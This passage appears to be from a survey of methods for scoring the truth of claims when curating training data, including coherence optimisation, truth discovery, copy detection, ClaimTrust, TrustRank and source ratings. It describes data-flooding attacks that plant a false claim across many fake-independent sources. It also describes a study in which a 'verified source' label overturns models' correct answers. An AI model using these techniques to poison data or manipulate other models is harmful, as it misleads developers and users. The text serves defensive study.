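Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define coherence as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a set of answers as a whole. More probable sets have shorter descriptions, so choosing them favours answers that follow a common pattern over unrelated ones. They prove that using a pretrained model to judge coherence gives the best available lower bound on worst-case accuracy, but they stress that this doesn't make it the best method in practice.

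One experiment by Qiu and colleagues supports the view that falsehoods are harder to fit together. They used GPT-5 to write both honest solutions to hard maths problems and wrong ones meant to convince. A very small model assigned higher probabilities to the wrong solutions when it scored each one separately. But when the researchers measured how much related solutions helped the model predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. They note that unintentional mistakes might not show the same pattern.

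Too much emphasis on coherence can also reduce accuracy. In another experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to maths problems to fit its other answers. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, but the average run had peaked at 45.9% about halfway through. Finding the right moment to stop would require checking against some known correct answers.

Qiu and colleagues also respond to the objection that their approach could settle on a coherent conspiracy theory. They argue that the pretrained model already contains a great deal of knowledge, so claims that contradict that knowledge will score badly. This answer is reasonable for improving a finished model but less helpful for choosing pretraining data, because the scoring model has probably learned from a similar collection. If most pages in that collection repeat a mistake, the correction will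 seem less coherent than the mistake.

### Stress tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether methods of this kind find truth or just the most noticeable pattern in the data. They had a model label examples repeatedly, using its own earlier labels as a guide. This method is related to Internal Coherence Maximization, which they didn't run, but takes less compute. They also tested several methods that read an answer from the numbers inside the model.

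One test used LIAR, a dataset of PolitiFact statements labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated. When the researchers asked for factual correctness, most methods gave labels that matched political leaning more closely than factual correctness. The only exceptions combined many readings of the model's internal state.

Claims from one political side often fit together well, so a program that looks for the most coherent set of claims in a claim graph could accept one side's claims and reject the other's. The curator might not notice, because the resulting labels would contain few contradictions.

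Endorsements had a similar effect. When Canavan and colleagues added a line saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements as about maths, so they would probably confidently label the opinion column on the bridge true or false.

These experiments used Llama models from 2024, which had to answer without reasoning step by step, so current models may do better. But a curator would have trouble telling whether they do, since people use these methods when they have no correct labels to compare with.

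Another test measured how well methods could spot malicious computer commands when 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. This imbalance is relevant because most claims in a training set are presumably true. Only one method had an AUROC above 0.75. It learned from a separate set of easy questions with known answers, and reached 0.87 with the larger of the two models. A curator could easily supply a set like that, but on LIAR its predictions still matched political leaning more closely than the facts.

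## Scoring claims by agreement between documents

Truth discovery uses the pattern of agreement between sources to estimate which claims are true and, at the same time, which sources are reliable. Choosing the most coherent set of claims, by contrast, mostly ignores who makes each one. Database researchers developed truth discovery because sources that describe the same thing usually conflict, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) note in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*.

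### From majority vote to weighted sources

The simplest method is majority vote, which accepts whatever most sources claim. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) points out that majority vote fails when most sources are unreliable, for instance on an obscure fact. Majority vote also ignores how accurate a source has been on other questions, so a source that is often wrong keeps its full vote.

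Truth discovery methods alternate between judging claims using the current estimates of reliability and updating those estimates using the judgements. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, did this for patient records, estimating each observer's error rates without knowing the patients' true answers. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies their model to anaesthetists who rate patients' health. The model estimates the kinds of error each rater makes, so it can distinguish a doctor who often misses illness from one who often sees illness in healthy patients.

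In a simplified version, each source s has a single reliability r, the probability that it is right. A source that is wrong picks one of n wrong values at random. The program starts every source at the same reliability and repeats these steps until the numbers settle:

1. Give each source the weight w = n r / (1 − r).
2. For each possible value v, multiply the weights of the sources that give it. P(v), the probability that v is true, is this product divided by the sum of the products for all possible values.
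3. Set each source's r to the average of P(v) over the values it gives.

Suppose the bridge can only have opened in 1931 or 1932, so n = 1. Web pages A and B give 1931, the archive record T gives 1932, and all three start at r = 0.6, so each has a weight of 1.5. The product of the weights is 1.5² = 2.25 for 1931 and 1.5 for 1932, so P(1931) = 2.25/3.75 = 0.60. This keeps r at 0.6 for A and B but lowers it to 0.4 for T. P(1931) rises to 0.77 in the second round and 0.97 in the third, when the program rates the archive record as almost always wrong. The program is now nearly certain of 1931 because two of the three documents give that year, even though page B only copied page A.

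The method works much better when it can estimate each source's accuracy from many other questions. If T is right on 95% of them and A and B are each right on 60%, T's weight is 19 and P(1932) is 19/(19 + 2.25), or 89%. It would take eight pages like A to outweigh T. But eight copies of page A would also outweigh it, because the rule treats all sources as independent.

TruthFinder, a 2008 method by Yin, Han and Yu, has the same weakness. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, explain that it scores a claim by the probability that at least one of its sources is right, and ignores sources that give a different value. If A and B are each right with probability 0.6, 1931 would get 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If T is right with probability 0.8, 1932 would get 0.80, so the two probabilities would add up to 1.64. To allow for copying, TruthFinder shrinks such scores by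 the same factor for every source, whether or not it copies.

### Omissions and false claims

Some questions have several right answers. Zhao and colleagues give the example of three websites that list the cast of a Harry Potter film. The first lists Daniel Radcliffe, Emma Watson and Rupert Grint. The second lists only Radcliffe, and the third lists Radcliffe, Watson and, wrongly, Johnny Depp. Majority vote rejects both Depp and Grint, since only one of the three sites lists each of them. Lowering the threshold to a third accepts both.

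Their Latent Truth Model separates them by estimating the share of true values each source includes and the share of false values it leaves out. The second website omits a lot but adds nothing false, so the model gives little weight to its omission of Grint. It also gives little weight to the third website's claim about Depp, because that website adds false names. The program starts by labelling every claim true or false at random. It then goes through the claims repeatedly, drawing a new label for each from the probability implied by its sources' records on the other claims.

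On author lists from 879 online booksellers, a variant of the model correctly judged 99.5% of the possible authors listed for 100 hand-checked books. But Zhao and colleagues had to build in the assumption that sources rarely make false claims. Without it, the model could swap true and false throughout and fit the data just as well. The assumption is reasonable for booksellers, but on a subject where most pages repeat a myth, it would lead the model to rate the myth as true.

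Web text also rarely comes in clear lists. A website that names two of three actors has implicitly left one out, but if page A doesn't mention the bridge's architect, that isn't evidence about who the architect was.

A newer approach gives a language model each source's claims and asks it for the answer. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (Kucuk, Paton and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini on data about books, films and flights. The best prompts beat the Latent Truth Model and three other methods, including majority vote, on all three datasets. However, the model's training data may have included some of the authors and directors, an advantage it wouldn't have with an obscure bridge. Repetition in a prompt can also sway language models, so this approach doesn't remove the problem of copying.

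### What ClaimTrust rewards

Qian and colleagues designed ClaimTrust, the system that linked claims in political news articles, to score whole documents by a method similar to PageRank, Google's original way of ranking web pages. Every document starts at 0.5, or at 1 if the curator trusts it. The program then updates each document's score s by the formula

new s = 0.15 × starting score + 0.85 × (1 + P − N)/2.

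P is the average current score of the documents that support the claim, and N is the average for those that contradict it. Either is 0 if there are no such documents. The program repeats the update until the scores stop changing, which took 22 rounds in the paper's example.

Qian and colleagues tested the trust scores on 200 questions, using a program that searched the articles and passed what it found to a language model. One version ranked the articles only by similarity to the question, and the other also used the trust scores. Each version gave the expected answer to three questions (1.5%). A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1, and the average grade was 0.365 without the trust scores and 0.406 with them.

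The second result is weak evidence that true claims get higher scores. When 197 of 200 answers lack the expected text, something more basic is wrong with the search or the test, and the grader may have preferred answers for reasons other than accuracy. The dataset labels each article as trustworthy or potentially unreliable, so comparing the scores with these labels would have been a more direct test. According to the abstract, verified documents get higher scores, but the paper gives no figures for this.

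The formula itself shows what the scores reward. A document with no links stays at 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.5. If two documents support each other and have no other links, they end up with the same score s, where

s = 0.075 + 0.425 (1 + s), so s = 0.5/0.575 = 0.8696.

This is the highest score any document can reach unless the curator trusts some documents in advance. Any group whose members only support one another gets this score, even if they all repeat the same mistake. In Qian and colleagues' example output, four of 28 documents score exactly 0.8696 and another four score exactly 0.5000. Most of these eight probably belong to such groups or have no links.

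For the bridge, let every link run both ways with a weight of 1. A and B support each other and both contradict T. If a is the score of each web page and t the score of the record, then

a = 0.5 + 0.425 (a − t) and t = 0.5 − 0.425 a,

which gives a = 0.729 and t = 0.190. The table shows how this changes with the collection.

| Texts in the collection | Each page giving 1931 | Each record giving 1932 |
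|---|---|---|
| A and T | 0.351 | 0.351 |
| A, B and T | 0.729 | 0.190 |
| A, 999 copies of it and T | 0.729 | 0.190 |
| A, B and T, with T trusted at the start | 0.648 | 0.300 |
| A, B, T and a second record | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A, B, T and a second record, with T trusted at the start | 0.394 | 0.670 for T, 0.617 for the other |

The curator's trust in the archive record isn't enough to change the outcome, because the starting score has a weight of only 0.15. At least one other document must also support the record.

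Because the formula averages the links instead of adding them, the thousandth copy of page A has no more effect than the second. This limits the damage from mass copying, but it also discards good evidence. Against two copied pages, a hundred independent archives that agreed on 1932 would score 0.5, the same as two archives.

Disagreement also lowers the score of every document involved. If one page contradicts one record, both score 0.351, which is less than a document whose claims no other document discusses. The opinion column about the bridge, which has no links to the texts that date it, would score 0.5. A curator who kept every document that scored at least 0.5 would keep the column and both web pages, and drop the only text with the correct date.

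### When prevalence is evidence

Prevalence can be good evidence when sources are independent, like the witnesses who all name the same suspect. Suppose that eleven sources answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 60% of the time. If they are independent, the probability that most of them are right is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the eleven. This comes to 75%. Eleven copies of one source are right 60% of the time, like the source itself. They don't all have to be copies, either. If six of the eleven copy one another, those six always form the majority, and the result is 60% again whatever the other five claim.

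Adding independent sources makes a majority vote less accurate if each source is usually wrong. With eleven independent sources that are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 25% of the time. This can happen with popular misconceptions.

For the bridge's date, a curator would therefore need to know how many independent sources the pages ultimately rely on, such as a 1932 newspaper, the council's minutes or the builder's accounts.

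### Detecting copies

Dong and colleagues detect copying by looking for errors that sources share. Two careful writers working independently will often give the same correct date for a bridge, but they will rarely make the same mistake.

They use this to calculate the odds that one source copied from another. In their main experiment, they assume that a fifth of pairs are linked by copying, that a copier takes 80% of its values from the other source, that sources are wrong 20% of the time, and that each question has 100 possible wrong answers. Each correct value that two sources share then multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared error multiplies them by about 400, and each disagreement divides them by five.

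The odds of copying between pages A and B start at 1 to 4. If the program treats 1931 as wrong, the shared error raises them to 100 to 1. If it treats 1931 as right, they rise only to 0.3 to 1, a probability of 23%. Detecting copying therefore depends on knowing which claims are true, and vice versa, so the program estimates each in turn.

In a small example by Dong and colleagues, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources have copied a third, with some changes. Majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. The program at first also calculates a 0.87 probability of copying between two independent sources, because they agree on three researchers. That probability falls to 0.18 once the program classifies those three values as correct, while the probability for the real copiers stays close to 1. Allowing for copying gets four employers right, and estimating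 each source's accuracy as well gets all five.

A single disputed fact provides much less evidence. Even if the program is 99% sure that B copied A, it still gives B's claim 1 − 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.21 of a vote, in case B's owner found the date independently. So 1931 would win by 1.21 votes to 1, unless T had been more accurate on other facts. The assumption of 100 possible errors may also be wrong. If people commonly make only two mistakes about the date, a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by 8 instead of 400.

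On real data from 877 online bookstores, majority vote gave exactly the right author list for 71% of 100 hand-checked books. Accounting only for each bookstore's estimated accuracy raised this to 79%, accounting only for copying raised it to 83%, and accounting for both raised it to 87%. The program also identified the ten bookstores that others seemed to copy most. A majority vote among those ten was right on only 58% of the books, so being widely copied did not indicate accuracy.

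### Tracing claims to their origin

Another remedy is to find out where each page got its claim. In *Who said it, and Why?*, Zhang, Ives and Roth (2020) build a provenance graph, which links each statement to the earlier statements that led to it. In one example, several websites repeated the claim that Facebook was about to charge its users. Zhang and colleagues trace it to National Report, a fake news site.

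Their program searches for sentences similar to the claim. For each one, a language model decides whether the article's writer is making the statement or attributing it to someone else. The program then merges different names for one source, such as "New York Post" and "nypost.com", and links the statements into chains. It counts only the sources at the start of a chain, so if pages A and B both cited the same misprinted postcard, they would count as one vote for 1931.

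Zhang and colleagues found that counting votes only from the original sources was more accurate than counting a vote from every article. They tested this on 495 questions from FactCheck.org, using the top ten Google results for each. The gain also appeared with a method that estimates how trustworthy each source is.

The program found the sources of statements in news articles with an F1 score of 0.76, but it can't find a source that the writer never mentions. Page B's owner copied the date without crediting page A, so B would look like an original source. Even when the tracing works, it may leave one original source for 1931 and one for 1932, and the curator then has to decide which to believe.

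### Counting related models as one vote

Language models add another kind of dependence, since pages written by the same model may share its errors even if no one copied anything. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) tested a remedy on 13 agents built on five base models. Six of the agents used Llama 3.2, four used Qwen 2.5 and the other three each used a different model. The method divides one vote among the agents that share a base model, so each Llama agent gets a sixth of a vote. It then alternates between updating the reliability of each agent and the probability of each answer, much as Dawid and Skene's method does.

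On 160 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers many academic subjects, the method answered 71.6% correctly, compared with 62.4% for majority vote. On 10,000 questions the gap was smaller, at 70.7% compared with 67.4%. The first pass alone did about as well as the full method, so nearly all of the improvement came from dividing the votes.

The older methods did worse than majority vote on the 160 questions. Dawid and Skene's method scored 50.0% and TruthFinder 52.5%. The Llama agents were the largest and least accurate group, but they agreed with one another, so Dawid and Skene's method rated them the most reliable. It gave the Llama agents' most common answer on 98.8% of the questions, and that answer was right only 47% of the time. With 13 independent simulated agents, the same method beat majority vote by 99.2% to 97.8%, so its poor score on the 160 questions was due to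 dependence between the agents.

Dividing the votes can reduce accuracy when the largest group is right. Berti-Equille repeated the MMLU test with many smaller selections of agents. The new method beat majority vote in 98% of random selections where the largest group was weaker than the rest, but lost in 84% of those where that group was the most accurate. She tried two statistics for telling these cases apart without known answers, and neither worked. The method also did worse than majority vote in most selections on TruthfulQA, perhaps because models from different developers have learned the same misconceptions.

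On three of the four benchmarks, picking the agent that did best on 20 labelled questions was more accurate than every method of combining answers. It reached 80.5% on the MMLU sample. A curator could hand-check 20 claims from each of the largest websites in a collection, but not from each of millions of small ones. The agents were all open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and they answered the same multiple-choice questions, whereas web pages answer different questions and few disclose which model wrote them.

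### Flooding the web with a claim

False reports can spread across many sources without anyone planning it. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a supposed second bankruptcy of United Airlines. Someone who knows that a curator scores claims by agreement could also spread false reports on purpose.

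Dong and colleagues simulated such an attack on their copy detector. They started with 25 ordinary sources and added falsifiers that all gave the same false value for one item. The attack failed even with 1,000 falsifiers when they copied all their other values from one source. Six were enough when they copied only half of their other values and filled in the rest at random, which made them look independent. Four were enough when they copied 80% of their other values from a source that was otherwise always right.

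Changing many facts at once was harder for the accurate falsifiers, which needed more than 700 sources to change five values. Falsifiers that copied half of their values needed at most 100 sources to change 50. In 2009, an attacker would have had to write or collect the rest of the content on those websites. A language model can now produce it cheaply, with different wording on every page and mostly correct facts around the false one.

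Berti-Equille tested a similar attack by adding artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer to each of a set of school science questions. The accuracy of majority vote collapsed once these attackers outnumbered the other agents. Dividing votes by base model kept accuracy at about 86% however many attackers there were, but only when the program knew that they shared a model. When the attackers hid their shared model, grouping agents by how often they agreed still gave about 72% accuracy. Grouping them by shared errors, as Dong and colleagues do, gave only about 46%, because the program had accepted the attackers' answers as correct and so counted no shared errors among them.

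Grouping sources by agreement therefore seems the safer choice against flooding, but it also discounts sources that agree because they are right. It can only reduce a flood to about one vote, which is still enough to prevail when there are no other votes. Suppose someone makes up a bridge and publishes two web pages giving the same opening year. No archive has a record of the bridge, so nothing contradicts the pages, and ClaimTrust would give both a score of 0.8696.

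## Scoring claims by the standing of their source

Checking whether sources agree can't expose the two pages about the invented bridge, but a curator might still doubt them because they come from unknown websites. People often judge claims by their source. *Social web and Wikipedia* (2025) uses the term epistemic trust for situations where we have to believe others to get information about the world. Nobody can check every claim, least of all a curator with billions of them. One judgement about a source also covers everything it publishes, including claims that no other text mentions.

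A source's standing can enter a claim graph through the seed set, popularity, published ratings or the language model that judges the claims. Curators choose seeds and ratings deliberately, but a model's tendencies can change the scores without anyone noticing.

### Seed sets

TrustRank shows how a few trusted sources can be enough to score a very large collection. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, designed it to find web spam, meaning pages that exist to mislead search engines. It relies on their observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. The trust score of page p is

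t(p) = 0.85 × Σ t(q)/k(q) + 0.15 × d(p).

The sum covers every page q that links to p, and k(q) is the number of pages that q links to. The starting trust d totals 1, divided equally among the seeds, with zero for all other pages. A page with many links passes on less trust through each link, because its owner probably chose them less carefully.

Suppose the council's website is the only seed and links to web page A and a bus timetable. If there are no other links, the council scores 0.15 and page A scores 0.85 × 0.15/2 = 0.064. Page B and the archive record T score zero. The council may have linked to page A for its photographs without reading the date, but the link still raises A's score. A claim graph can avoid this by spreading trust along links that record agreement, as ClaimTrust does, although trusting T from the start wasn't enough to make 1932 win there.

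Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million websites. One of them reviewed 1,250 candidates by hand, and they kept 178 as seeds. They accepted only sites controlled by a clearly identifiable authority, such as a government body, a university or a company, because such sites were less likely to deteriorate. So "trusted" here partly meant "official". *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) makes the general point that the choice of seeds shapes how trust is defined.

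The researchers sorted the sites into 20 groups by score. In a hand-checked sample, the top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam. With PageRank, which scores pages by their incoming links without any seeds, almost 20% of the second-highest group was spam. But 13.2 million sites, more than 40% of the total, had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them a score of zero. This does little harm in a search engine, which would rank those sites low anyway, but a curator who filtered by the same score could lose a small archive that holds the only correct record of something. The score also doesn't measure accuracy, since a site without spam can still have the wrong date for the bridge.

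### Popularity and accuracy

PageRank treats a page as important if other important pages link to it, which mostly measures popularity. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) at Google instead used truth discovery to score each website by the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct.

The paper's main addition was to separate a website's errors from those of the programs that extract facts from it. In its example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs read these pages and together return each answer 12 times. Counting every reading as a source would produce a tie. The paper's method also estimates how accurate each program is, so it can attribute many of the "Kenya" readings to bad extraction and avoid penalising pages that had the right answer.

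Dong and colleagues applied this to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored 5.6 million websites. In a random sample of 2,000 sites, the scores were almost unrelated to PageRank. They hand-checked 100 sites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. Most of the 15 rejected sites stated only trivial facts, such as a Hindi film website repeatedly listing the films' language as Hindi, and none was rejected for factual errors. They also checked 15 popular gossip sites. Fourteen were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

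This is good evidence that popularity is a poor measure of accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the accuracy score works, because the hand check covered only high-scoring sites and so couldn't show how many accurate sites scored low.

Using Freebase, a large database of facts, also brought authority back into the scoring. When the researchers set each site's starting accuracy by comparing it with Freebase, the average squared error of their main method fell from 0.105 to 0.054. But Freebase also supplied most of the answers they used to measure the error, so some of the improvement came from using the same source for both. They counted a value as false if Freebase listed only a different one. If Freebase had given 1931 for the bridge, the archive's accuracy score would have fallen because it gave the correct year.

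### Ratings of news outlets

A curator can also use ratings that people have already made. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, uses nine criteria, such as whether a site publishes false content and whether it corrects its errors. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, sites that score below 60 out of 100 count as unreliable.

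The best argument for using such ratings is that different raters largely agree. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings that together cover 11,520 websites. The correlations between them ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement, even though the raters used different criteria. After the researchers estimated the missing ratings, a single underlying score explained 68% of the variation. The raters seem to be measuring something real about journalistic standards, but Lin and colleagues note that a bias common to all the raters would remain in the combined score. Uscinski makes the same objection to agreement among fact-checkers.

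The raters agree more about how websites rank than about what scores they should get. With a cutoff of 0.60, 80% of the sites in one set of ratings would fail, compared with 29% in another. Much of that gap arises because the sets cover different sites, but raters can also score the same site very differently. Common Dreams, a news site, got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from a group of professional fact-checkers. A filter could therefore keep or delete the whole site depending on which set of ratings the curator used.

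Ratings of whole sites are also weak evidence about single claims. Lin and colleagues point out that low-rated sites often reproduce articles from better ones, such as the Associated Press. The same correct report would then get a high score on one site and a low score on another.

Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) show in *TRACE* how easily a source's standing can become a label for truth. They labelled each of more than 140,000 statements with a weighted average of three ratings of the outlet that published it. Because most of the scores were high, the team also damaged some texts and multiplied their labels by an estimate of how much information had survived, which was 0.5 for texts with altered numbers.

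Suppose an outlet rated 0.9 reports that the bridge opened in 1932. If the program multiplies the year by 1.5, the year becomes 2898 and the text gets the label 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. An undamaged text that gives 1932 on a site rated 0.4 gets 0.40, so the true statement has the lower label.

Chandra and colleagues trained a small model on these labels, and in one test its scores explained 78% of the variation in the labels. The test excluded websites used for training, so the model couldn't score well just by memorising outlets. However, the test labels came from the same ratings as the training labels. The result therefore shows that the model can predict an outlet's standing and detect damaged text, but it doesn't show that the model can tell true statements from false ones.

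### The habits of the judging model

Even if a curator uses no ratings, the graph may favour certain sources because the model that judges the claims favours them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured this effect in 13 open models in *Whose Facts Win?*. They used 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a person, building or event, and asked the models which value was right. The subjects were invented, so the models could not know the answer. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the probability of each answer changed.

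Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Government agencies came first in the combined ranking. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

Repetition reversed the ranking. When a social media user's table appeared twice and a government agency's once, every model favoured the user's, although the copy added no new source. Repeating the table shifted the models' preferences by an average of 30 percentage points. Attributing a single table to two users shifted preferences by only 6 points, so the models were responding more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. A curator should therefore remove copies before showing a model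 the evidence. Otherwise, page B will strengthen the case for 1931 regardless of how the model rates its source.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models distinguish between reliable and unreliable news sites. In each of nearly 670,000 trials, the researchers asked one of 13 models a question with a numerical answer, told it that a named site had given a certain figure, and asked again. They used 132 real sites and took the reliability scores from Lin and colleagues. The size of the models' revisions correlated only weakly with a site's reliability (0.03) and popularity (0.07). Larger and newer models did no better, and GPT-5's correlation with reliability was also 0.03.

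The models had some information about the sites. When asked to rate them, they gave ratings that correlated at 0.41 with the experts' scores. Having to give a rating first also made the models use it more, since their revisions then correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. But the revisions still correlated at only 0.09 with the experts' scores.

These results are compatible with those of Schuster and colleagues. Models react to the difference between a government agency and an anonymous username, but hardly to the difference between a careful newspaper and a careless one. The second distinction is more useful to a curator of news articles.

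Models can also accept a wrong answer attributed to a source, even on questions they otherwise answer correctly. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, took trivia questions that eight models had answered correctly and added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was wrong. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, this overturned between 45% and 88% of the correct answers. In most of the models, the same wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert.

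Kumar and Chopra tested whether deferring to a source and agreeing with a user are the same tendency in a model. They looked for a pattern in the models' internal numbers that went with each, and then removed it. In three open models, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user pattern reduced it by 11 at most. The separation was incomplete, since in OLMo 3.1 removing the source pattern also reduced agreement with wrong users by 37 points, slightly more than removing the user pattern did. Still, a developer who has trained a model not to flatter its users can't assume that it will resist a web page that labels its own date "verified".

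A curator could remove source names and words such as "verified" before the model judges the evidence, then add the source's standing as a separate number. The curator could see and change how much the standing contributes to a claim's score, though this wouldn't make the standing more accurate.

### When the official source was wrong

The World Health Organization's early statements on how covid spreads show that even the most authoritative source can be mistaken. On 28 March 2020 it posted a "fact check" that read "COVID-19 is NOT airborne", as *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* recounts. WHO's scientific brief the next day, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), was more careful. It described droplets and contact as the main routes and noted that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported airborne transmission, which is a weaker claim than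 saying that no such transmission happens.

In July, 239 scientists from 32 countries published an open letter with evidence that smaller particles could infect people. According to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, WHO replied that the evidence was unconvincing. But that month a WHO official acknowledged that airborne spread in crowded, poorly ventilated places "cannot be ruled out", according to WHYY's *WHO: Aerosolized particles unlikely to be significant source of COVID-19 transmission*.

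WHO didn't add airborne transmission to its official document until December 2021, according to Nogrady (2024). In November 2022 its chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said that WHO should have announced airborne transmission much earlier, given the evidence available at the time.

Suppose a curator had used the weights from truth discovery to score the claim that covid spreads through the air in ordinary indoor spaces. WHO has a reliability of 0.95, which gives it a weight of 0.95/0.05 = 19. The open letter has a reliability of 0.6 and a weight of 1.5. Without either source, the claim would have a probability of 50%.

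| Date | WHO's position | Probability using only WHO's latest position | Probability if its old statements still count |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March 2020 | against | 5% | 5% |
| July 2020, after the letter | against | 7% | 7% |
| Later in July 2020 | not ruled out | 60% | 7% |
| December 2021 | for | 97% | 60% |

In March the graph would have rejected a true claim with high confidence, and the letter would have made almost no difference. The last column shows why each claim needs a date and a record of what has replaced it. Without these, WHO's old statements would have kept counting against its new one.

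The result also depends on how the curator counts the scientists. If each signatory had counted as an independent source with a reliability of 0.6, eight of them would have outweighed WHO, since their combined odds would have been (0.6/0.4)⁸, or about 26 to 1. But they all signed one text, so counting them separately would be the same mistake as counting copied pages as separate sources.

Official sources have the same problem. *How did we get here* notes that other public health agencies also downplayed airborne spread early in 2020, and traces part of the uncertainty to historical definitions of how diseases spread. Experts who learned the same definitions can make the same mistake without copying one another. Adding five agencies to the graph as independent sources would have greatly raised the confidence score of their shared claim without adding much evidence.

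A program that looks for existing fact-checks could have done more damage by finding WHO's post and applying its verdict to every similar claim. A program that kept the evidence separate from the source's standing would have had a better chance of scoring the claim correctly. The March brief's finding that an analysis had not reported airborne transmission justified a verdict of "not enough information". A curator who used that verdict and kept the low-scoring texts instead of deleting them could have rescored them as the evidence changed.

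This case doesn't show that curators should ignore official sources. People remember it because WHO was wrong, and the same graph would also have given low scores to many outsiders who were wrong about covid. To find out how often standing misleads, a curator would need to look at disputes in general, not just famous reversals.

### Testing whether authority adds information

Such a test has to treat each subject separately. Suppose the council's website makes 900 claims about traffic, of which 95% are right, and 100 about local history, of which 60% are right. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, which gives it a weight of 10.8. But its weight should be 1.5 for a local history claim, such as the opening date of a bridge, so a single score for the whole site makes that claim count about seven times as much as it should.

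*Topical TrustRank* partly addresses this by using separate seed sets for different topics. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that a website about medicines is more credible on medicines than on films, but that nobody has reliability ratings by source and subject at scale. A curator would have to measure them:

1. On a fixed date, draw a random sample of disputed claims in each subject. For each one, record the standing of its source and a separate score based only on the evidence.
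2. Wait for new evidence to settle some of the claims. It should come from outside the rated sources, such as a newspaper from the week the bridge opened or a strength test of its girders. If the curator accepted an authority's own later statement as the answer, the test would partly measure whether authorities agree with themselves.
3. Among claims with similar evidence scores, compare how often those from high-standing and low-standing sources turned out to be true.

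For example, take claims with an evidence score of about 0.6, with 100 from high-standing sources and 100 from low-standing sources in each subject. In engineering, 78 of the claims from high-standing sources turn out to be true, compared with 45 from low-standing ones. In local history, the figures are 61 and 58. Standing should affect the score in engineering because it adds a lot of information there. In local history, the difference is well within the margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the curator has no good reason to use standing.

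A curator who didn't want to wait could use old disputes instead, but a current language model's training data probably includes their outcomes. If the model judged the evidence on airborne covid correctly today, it might be reproducing the answer from that data. The curator would need a model whose training data ended before the dispute was settled, or an algorithm that uses only the texts and links from that time.

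Both versions of the test leave out claims that nobody ever settles, which probably include most claims about small bridges. The curator would have to assume that a source's standing predicts truth about as well for unsettled claims as for settled ones.

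## Turning scores into training data

Once documents have scores, a curator can use them to remove texts, weight them, label them or rewrite them. Ordinary pretraining minimises the sum of the documents' losses. The loss of a document d is

L(d) = −Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to token xᵢ after reading the tokens before it. If s(d) is the document's score, the four uses change training as follows:

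1. To remove texts, the program minimises Σ L(d) over only those documents with s(d) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold that the curator sets.
2. To weight texts, it minimises Σ s(d) L(d) over all documents. Doubling a document's weight has roughly the effect of adding a second copy.
3. To label texts, it puts a label c, such as the score, in front of each document and minimises −Σ ln p(xᵢ | c, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). The sum covers only the document's own tokens, so the model learns to use the label but not to write it.
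4. To rewrite texts, it changes the wording and then minimises the ordinary loss on the new version.

ClaimTrust's formula gave 0.729 to each of the web pages A and B, which date the bridge to 1931, and 0.190 to the archive record T, which correctly gives 1932. Removing texts that score below 0.5 would delete the only one with the correct date. Weighting each text by its score keeps the record but cuts its share of the total weight from one-third to 0.190/(0.729 + 0.729 + 0.190), or about 12%. The probability of 1931 that minimizes the model's training loss then rises from 67% to 88%, so weighting is also worse than leaving the data unchanged.

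When the scores are right, a threshold works better than weighting. With a second archive record and some trust in T from the start, the pages scored 0.394 and the records 0.670 and 0.617. A threshold of 0.5 would remove the pages and leave only 1932, while weighting would only raise 1932's share from 50% to 62%. A curator who isn't sure of the scores could remove only the lowest-scoring texts and weight the rest.

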